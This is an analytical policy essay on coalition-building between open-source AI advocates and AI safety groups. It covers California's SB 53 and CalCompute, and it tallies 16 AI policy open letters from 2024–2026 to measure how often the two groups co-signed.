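A combined bill gives each partner something to campaign for. After the Assembly vote, Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) put access to computing power first and the safety rules second, while the Office of Senator Scott Wiener put the safety rules first. The number of supporters more than tripled between April and September, although some of that growth probably came from the extra time and the sponsors' recruiting. Anthropic's letter discussed the disclosure rules and whistleblower protection but not CalCompute, so at least one supporter was drawn by the disputed provisions.

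Some provisions also work better together. SB 53's whistleblower protection would have been weaker without the developer rules. The March version of the bill protected employees who reported a critical risk or a false statement about how the company managed it. The developer rules extended that protection to employees who reported violations of the company's safety plan, which are much easier to recognise than a risk of mass death.

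The main argument against combining shared and disputed provisions is the 2024 veto of SB 1047. Newsom objected to the bill's rules for developers, but his veto also blocked its whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. Employees of AI companies waited another year for protection. The July text of SB 53 had a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part, but such a clause doesn't protect against a veto.

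Widely supported provisions can also become concessions in negotiations over the rest of a bill. When the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote about the whole bill in July, they also asked Wiener to exclude contractors from the definition of an employee. By September, the bill no longer protected contractors. If the whistleblower section had stayed in its own bill, the trade groups might still have objected, but Wiener would not have had safety plan requirements to protect by making concessions.

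A separate bill also gives clearer evidence of what each group supports, because an open-source organisation can endorse a computing programme without appearing to accept audits. The Senate's unanimous vote in May suggests that such a bill can pass without the disputed rules, though a programme that costs nothing until a later budget is easier to support unanimously.

A separate CalCompute bill could be neglected. Safety groups would probably give most of their time to the developer rules, and open-source advocates did nothing visible for CalCompute in 2025, even when it was half of a short bill. Economic Security California Action would be most likely to champion the bill, but it might have to work largely alone.

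CalCompute gains nothing legally from sharing a bill with safety plans. It lacks money, so a drafter could put it in its own bill and request funding for the planning consortium in the same year's budget. The Government Operations Agency estimated the consortium's cost at $2.5 million, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Whistleblower protection belongs with the developer rules, because those rules give employees something definite to report. A drafter who fears another veto could also introduce a basic version in a separate bill, written to take effect whether or not the larger bill does.

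If the sponsors want to recruit open-source advocates, they should invite an open-source group to co-sponsor the computing bill before it is introduced, and agree in writing to withdraw their own support if the author adds rules for developers. The agreement would not bind the legislature, but an author who added such rules would lose the sponsors' support. This would give the open-source group some protection against being listed as a sponsor of a bill it never meant to support.

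## How often the two groups signed the same letter

Open-source AI advocates stayed out of the coalition for SB 53, but they have signed other letters alongside AI safety advocates. Of 16 AI policy letters that organisations signed between April 2024 and July 2026, eight had signatories from both groups. Four asked Congress to fund or authorise AI work at NIST, the federal standards agency. The other four opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. None of the eight asked for public computing, whistleblower protection or a safe harbor for researchers.

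### Who counts as a member of each group

The open-source list consists of Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance. The safety list consists of the Center for AI Safety (including its Action Fund), Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy. A letter counts as co-signed if at least one organisation from each list signed it. Neither list includes companies that train models.

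Some signatories are close to one group without clearly belonging to it. The Linux Foundation, its AI branch (the LF AI & Data Foundation) and the Free Software Foundation campaign for open or free software in general. Those close to the safety group are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI Policy Institute, the Alliance for Secure AI and research bodies such as FAR.AI. Adding all of them to the lists leaves the total at eight.

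Americans for Responsible Innovation is a more important omission, since it signed ten of the 16 letters. It is on neither list because it works on AI policy in general. Counting it as a safety group would not change the total either, because it did not sign either of the two letters signed by open-source advocates but no safety group.

### The letters

The count of 16 excludes the first row because people signed that letter as individuals. "The Institute" is the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body at NIST that the government later renamed CAISI.

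| Date | Request | Signatories | Open-source AI advocates | AI safety advocates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | Safe harbor for researchers | Over 350 people | Executives at Hugging Face and Mozilla | Not established | No general legal protection |
| 23 Apr 2024 | $47.7 million more for NIST | 88 | EleutherAI, Hugging Face | Center for AI Safety, Center for AI Policy, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Not granted by May 2025 |
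| 29 Jul 2024 | A law authorising the Institute | 49 | EleutherAI | Center for AI Safety, Center for AI Policy, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Not enacted |
| Sep 2024 | CREATE AI Act | 14 | None | None | Bill lapsed |
| 21 Oct 2024 | A law authorising the Institute | 66 | EleutherAI, Hugging Face | Center for AI Safety, Center for AI Policy, Encode | Not enacted |
| 18 Nov 2024 | CREATE AI Act | 78 | EleutherAI, Hugging Face | None | Bill lapsed |
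| 15 May 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST | 24 | None | Center for AI Policy, Encode, Future of Life Institute | $55 million for NIST's AI work, $10 million of it for the Institute |
| 19 May 2025 | No federal ban on state AI laws | About 140 | Mozilla | Encode | Senate removed the ban |
| 10 Jun 2025 | Federal whistleblower bill | 22 | None | Encode, Secure AI Project | Not enacted |
| 25 Jun 2025 | No federal ban on state AI laws | About 140 | Mozilla | Encode | Senate removed the ban |
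| 30 Jun 2025 | No federal ban on state AI laws | Over 130 | None | Encode, Future of Life Institute | Senate removed the ban |
| 23 Jul 2025 | No ban through the AI Action Plan | About 140 | Mozilla | Encode | No ban, but the plan linked some funding to states' AI rules |
| 7 Aug 2025 | SB 53 | 34 | None | Encode, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project | Enacted; CalCompute unfunded |
| 19 Nov 2025 | No ban in the defence bill | Over 250 | Mozilla | Encode | Congress left the ban out |
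| 21 Apr 2026 | More money for NIST and the Institute | 26 | EleutherAI | Center for AI Safety | Not yet clear |
| 18 Jun 2026 | Reject the Great American AI Act | Over 100 | None | None | Not enacted |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Protect open weights and widen access to computing | 235 | EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla | None | No ban on open weights |

According to Mearian, the safe harbor letter had more than 150 signatories when it came out, including executives at Hugging Face and Mozilla. An executive's signature is good evidence of interest in the idea, but it does not commit the employer. The same applies to Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face signed as individuals. If a safety campaigner had also signed the safe harbor letter, it would show agreement between people in the two groups, but not between their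 organizations.

### Federal AI testing

EleutherAI and the Center for AI Safety (or its Action Fund) signed all four of the co-signed letters about NIST. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published the first, which had the most varied signatories, including the Free Software Foundation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and Palantir. They asked Senate appropriators for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, and said they had "a wide range of AI policy goals".

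NIST suits both groups because it can test models and publish standards but cannot stop anyone from releasing a model. The signatories of the July 2024 letter told Congress that NIST has no regulatory authority, and that the Institute would help organisations without the means to develop their own tests. Small open-source developers often lack those means. Safety advocates would get a government body that can measure dangerous abilities.

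In October 2024 the signatories went slightly further, asking in a letter published by SIIA (2024) for a law that would give the Institute resources for "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". They did not ask for a requirement to pass such tests, which would have amounted to a licence. Hugging Face, which had not signed in July, signed this time, as did Anthropic and Google.

Committees in both chambers approved bills to write the Institute into law, but that Congress ended without passing either. In May 2025, the signatories of the letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) were still asking for the same $47.7 million in funding. They pointed out that Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent for 2024 and then extended that budget through September 2025.

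NIST's next budget was larger. According to the April letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories (2026), Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. The Institute's share was $10 million, the same amount Congress provided to set it up in 2024. The increase followed the one NIST letter that no open-source advocate signed, so it is hard to attribute to cooperation between the two groups.

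The lack of a statute may have had consequences since. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials at the body, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the body's independence. An authorising law could have specified whom the staff report to, although neither 2024 letter included a request for such a clause.

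Fewer open-source advocates signed these letters after 2024. Hugging Face has not signed one since October of that year, and EleutherAI was the only one to sign in 2026. The total number of signatories also fell sharply, so the decline could have happened without the two groups drifting apart. EleutherAI and Hugging Face were two of 88 signatories in April 2024. At that rate, a letter with 24 signatories would have fewer than one open-source advocate on average, so it is unsurprising that none signed in May 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI did not sign that letter either. The simplest explanation is that the organisers recruited fewer organisations of every kind, perhaps because a new administration had made the subject less comfortable for them.

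### State AI laws

Mozilla and Encode both signed four letters that Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, sent in 2025 to oppose federal limits on state AI laws. The first went to Congress in May with about 140 signatories, while the House was considering a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Similar letters went to the Senate in June and the White House in July. In November, after supporters of the ban tried to add it to the annual defence bill, more than 250 organisations signed the fourth letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025).

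Encode was sponsoring SB 53, which a federal ban could have made useless. Mozilla, by contrast, had opposed SB 1047 the year before, and a ban would have protected open-source developers from any similar state bill. Mozilla signed anyway, probably because it also cares about privacy and consumer protection, which take up much of the letters. The letters describe chatbots that have sexual conversations with children, biased decisions in healthcare, and deepfakes. They mention cyberattacks and biological weapons in one sentence and do not mention open models.

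These letters are good evidence that Mozilla and Encode both wanted states to remain free to regulate AI, but they are not evidence that the two would agree on how states should use that freedom. In the first two letters, the signatories acknowledged that the budget bill contained "some provisions on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other".

The requests succeeded, at least in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban from the budget bill, and the defence bill released that December did not contain one. Mozilla and Encode deserve only a small part of the credit, because state legislators, attorneys general and members of Congress also opposed the ban. In a letter, members of Congress warned that the administration might use an executive order to threaten states' federal funding (Matsui, 2025), and President Trump signed such an order in December 2025.

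Neither Mozilla nor Encode signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter about the broad House draft that revived the idea of overriding some state laws. Its signatories liked the draft's transparency rules for large developers but said Congress could pass those separately. The Alliance for Secure AI signed, so the letter has a signature from a safety group if the longer list is used, but not from both groups. Mozilla and Encode may have objected to the draft in some other way, or may have seen more in it worth keeping.

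Of the 16 letters, the clearest successes were those that asked Congress not to do something. This is probably easier, because a proposal fails if Congress does nothing, whereas a new programme needs a law and then a budget. The comparison provides little evidence about whether having both groups sign a letter helps, because the Senate removed the ban after receiving letters that Mozilla had signed and one that it had not.

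### Requests that only one group signed

The CREATE AI Act seems the most likely subject for a letter that both groups could have signed. The first of the two letters came from a coalition led by TechNet, an association of technology executives, and none of its 14 signatories belonged to either group. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and about 50 universities and university bodies signed the second, dated 18 November 2024. They wanted computing power for researchers outside large companies and hoped the United States would lead in "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and a safety group would have had no reason to object to anything in the letter.

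Safety groups also asked for the CREATE AI Act in their letter of November 21, three days after the November 18 letter. The earlier letter does not seem to have both groups' names on it, possibly just because of who was on the organisers' mailing lists. If so, a drafter could fix this by emailing both groups.

There is less evidence of the two groups signing together on whistleblower protection. Encode and the Secure AI Project signed the June 2025 letter supporting the federal bill, along with established whistleblower organisations such as the Government Accountability Project. As with SB 53, the organisers may never have asked an open-source advocate to sign.

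The SB 53 letter is the strongest evidence against a broad coalition, because no open-source advocate signed it even though it praises CalCompute at some length. Encode and its co-signatories told the Assembly that the cluster would "democratize AI research in California". The 34 signatories included a union of iron workers, a charity concerned with animals and AI, and several small technology companies, so the sponsors had looked well beyond the usual safety groups. However, anyone who signed to support CalCompute was also supporting safety plans and, at that stage, compulsory audits.

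Open-source advocates had their own letter in July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asks policymakers to expand "access to compute for startups and researchers" and to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. Safety groups have supported similar measures. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that openness may be one of the best paths to safety and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. A safety group that wanted only the compute access would have had to endorse those positions to sign.

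Four days later, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes both letters. OpenAI signed the first as a company, and its chief scientist signed the second. Anthropic did not sign the first, but its chief executive signed the second and wrote separately that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". No advocacy organisation signed both letters.

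### Recounting

EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla are hard to classify. Mozilla is a non-profit foundation that owns a company, and its signature on these letters could be from either. The table shows how the total changes when the lists change. It also counts distinct requests, because several letters repeat an earlier one. There are seven requests: NIST's budget, the Institute's authorisation, the CREATE AI Act, the whistleblower bill, SB 53, opposition to a federal ban on state laws, and the open-weights letter.

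| Change to the lists | Co-signed letters, out of 16 | Co-signed requests, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| Remove EleutherAI | 6 | 3 |
| Remove Hugging Face | 8 | 3 |
| Remove Hugging Face and Mozilla | 4 | 2 |
| Remove EleutherAI and Hugging Face | 4 | 1 |
| Count EleutherAI in both groups | 10 | 5 |

Excluding EleutherAI removes the July 2024 and April 2026 letters from the count. The other two NIST letters still count because Hugging Face signed them. They show that both groups supported federal AI testing in 2024, but the claim that both still support it depends on EleutherAI's signature on the April 2026 letter.

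If companies are excluded, the total depends on whether Mozilla counts as one. Removing Hugging Face alone makes no difference, because EleutherAI signed every letter that Hugging Face did. Removing Mozilla as well eliminates all the letters about state laws. Removing other companies, such as Microsoft and Meta, doesn't affect the total, since they were on neither list, but it does change the makeup of the coalition. Both groups had joined a coalition led by others. About two-thirds of the October 2024 signatories were companies, investors or trade associations, and the first name on the list was the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association.

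In the last row, the November 2024 CREATE AI Act letter and even Microsoft's letter count as cooperation with safety advocates, although no safety campaign group signed either.

Under every version, the co-signatures come from very few organisations. Those on state-law letters come from Mozilla and Encode. EleutherAI and the Center for AI Safety signed all the other letters, and Hugging Face joined them on two. The open-source signatories differed by subject, as Mozilla never signed a NIST letter, and neither EleutherAI nor Hugging Face signed one about state laws. The AI Alliance signed none of the letters in the table, although IBM and Meta, which launched it, signed several under their own names.

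The size of the letters is another reason for caution. Seven of the 11 letters with more than 40 signatories were co-signed, compared with one of the five shorter letters. An organiser who recruits 250 organisations will probably include some that rarely agree, and Mozilla and Encode could each have signed without knowing that the other had. The one shorter letter that was co-signed, from April 2026, had only 26 signatories. It is arguably better evidence of a shared priority than the November 2025 letter, though it got much less attention.

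### What the sample may miss

Half of the letters in the table are co-signed, which overstates how often the two groups cooperate because the table concentrates on subjects where cooperation seemed possible. Each group also signs letters on subjects that the other ignores or opposes, and a complete collection would include many more such letters.

At least two other letters could change the results. The safety groups' letter of 21 November 2024 also had other signatories, and if any of them was an open-source advocate, the CREATE AI Act would have its first co-signature. Common Sense Media (2025) announced a May 2025 letter against the ban on state laws, which had 77 signatories. Encode helped lead that letter, so a single open-source signatory would make it co-signed, adding a ninth letter but no new request.

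Letters that organisations never put online are missing, including most of those in California's committee files. Responses to government consultations are also missing, and in these a group can support a provision without being asked to sign a shared text. Mozilla in particular might prefer to write at length in its own name, as it did about SB 1047.

A text search can also miss signatures. The April 2026 letter misspells EleutherAI as "EluetherAI", and without that name the letter would not count as signed by both groups. Organisers sometimes add names after publication, as with OpenAI on Microsoft's letter, so it helps to record the date a list was read when citing it.

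### Did any of these letters lead to a joint campaign?

The four Demand Progress letters come closest to a pattern, because Mozilla and Encode signed the same request repeatedly over six months. But the first three lists of signatories are nearly identical. Demand Progress probably asked earlier signatories to renew their support, which takes one reply to an email. Each organisation may therefore have made only two or three separate decisions across the four letters.

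Demand Progress says in *250+ Orgs to Congress*, its press release for the November letter, that it convened the letter and led the earlier campaign against the ban. The release names Mozilla first among the signatories and doesn't mention Encode. Encode was helping to lead other coalitions against the same ban. Its partners were Common Sense Media and two youth and children's groups in May, and included Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation in June. Mozilla is not on the June list, which came out five days after Mozilla and Encode had both signed a Demand Progress letter to the Senate.

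Mozilla and Encode seem to have worked on the same side through separate coalitions. If they had been planning together, it would be odd for Mozilla not to sign a letter that Encode led. Neither the letters nor the press release contains evidence of shared staff, shared money or a written plan, which would suggest that they coordinated.

The NIST letters show even less joint planning. Organisers usually put their own names first and list the other signatories alphabetically. The Center for AI Safety was among the five organisations at the top of the April 2024 letter, so it probably helped organise it, while EleutherAI and Hugging Face were in the alphabetical list below. No open-source advocate was at the top of any NIST letter, and by April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation was the only organisation there. A few organisers seem to have recruited signatories afresh for each letter,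 which is a practical way to gather support but doesn't require the signatories to do anything else together.

### Proposals that opponents wrote together

People who disagreed strongly about AI have written two texts together, which takes more effort than signing an existing one. No open-source advocacy organisation backed either text.

In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed four measures that they could both support after disagreeing about SB 1047. Ball was a policy analyst and Kokotajlo a former OpenAI researcher. TIME published the essay about two weeks after Newsom vetoed the bill. They proposed that frontier companies should:

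- tell the public when a model in development first reaches a major new capability, without explaining how they achieved it
- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow
- publish their reasons for thinking that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with trade secrets removed
- protect whistleblowers, starting from the final text of SB 1047.

Ball and Kokotajlo accommodated people who distrust regulation. Companies could adopt any of the measures voluntarily, and no authority would have to approve a company's safety argument before a release. The two also argued for publishing training goals on the same grounds as open-source code, which tends to become more secure when published because more people can find its faults. They expected the same of documents stating training goals.

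Their fourth measure is the most specific agreement on whistleblower protection between people on opposite sides of the SB 1047 dispute, and it named a text that a legislator could copy. The essay may have made the idea easier for others to accept, though that would be hard to trace. SB 53's sponsors did not mention the essay in their support letter.

Ball and Kokotajlo discussed their proposal in a joint interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, and Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* later placed them in "a growing coalition" of experts calling for transparency. Ball then worked at the White House and is now at OpenAI, where he signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Kokotajlo signed the SB 53 letter for his organisation, the AI Futures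 Project. Their personal agreement did not bring an organisation from either group into a campaign.

Kokotajlo also helped write the second text, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. He and two others who wrote "AI 2027" expect AI to transform the world, probably within a decade. Their co-authors Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect slower change, as with electricity or the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan are the Princeton researchers who argued against licensing and helped write the safe harbor proposal, and Narayanan signed Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness. They are academics rather than campaigners, but their views on these provisions are close to those of open-source advocates.

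The agreement began at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of the authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then brought the group together and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

The statement's signatories agree that stronger whistleblower protection and safe harbors for independent researchers would help, which are two of the provisions that no co-signed letter covers. They also want independent auditors to evaluate frontier models during and after training, and governments to build the expertise to understand AI, which is close to what the NIST signatories requested. They do not mention public computing or licences. The passage on whistleblowers and safe harbors is only two sentences long, so a drafter would still have to settle details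 that are harder to agree on, such as who counts as an employee and how long a researcher must wait before publishing.

The statement has not led to a bill or a campaign, but its authors are working together on metrics that would show early whether AI is developing as "AI 2027" predicts or more slowly. If they succeed, legislators could use the results to decide when stricter rules are justified. Kokotajlo and Narayanan would currently answer that question very differently.
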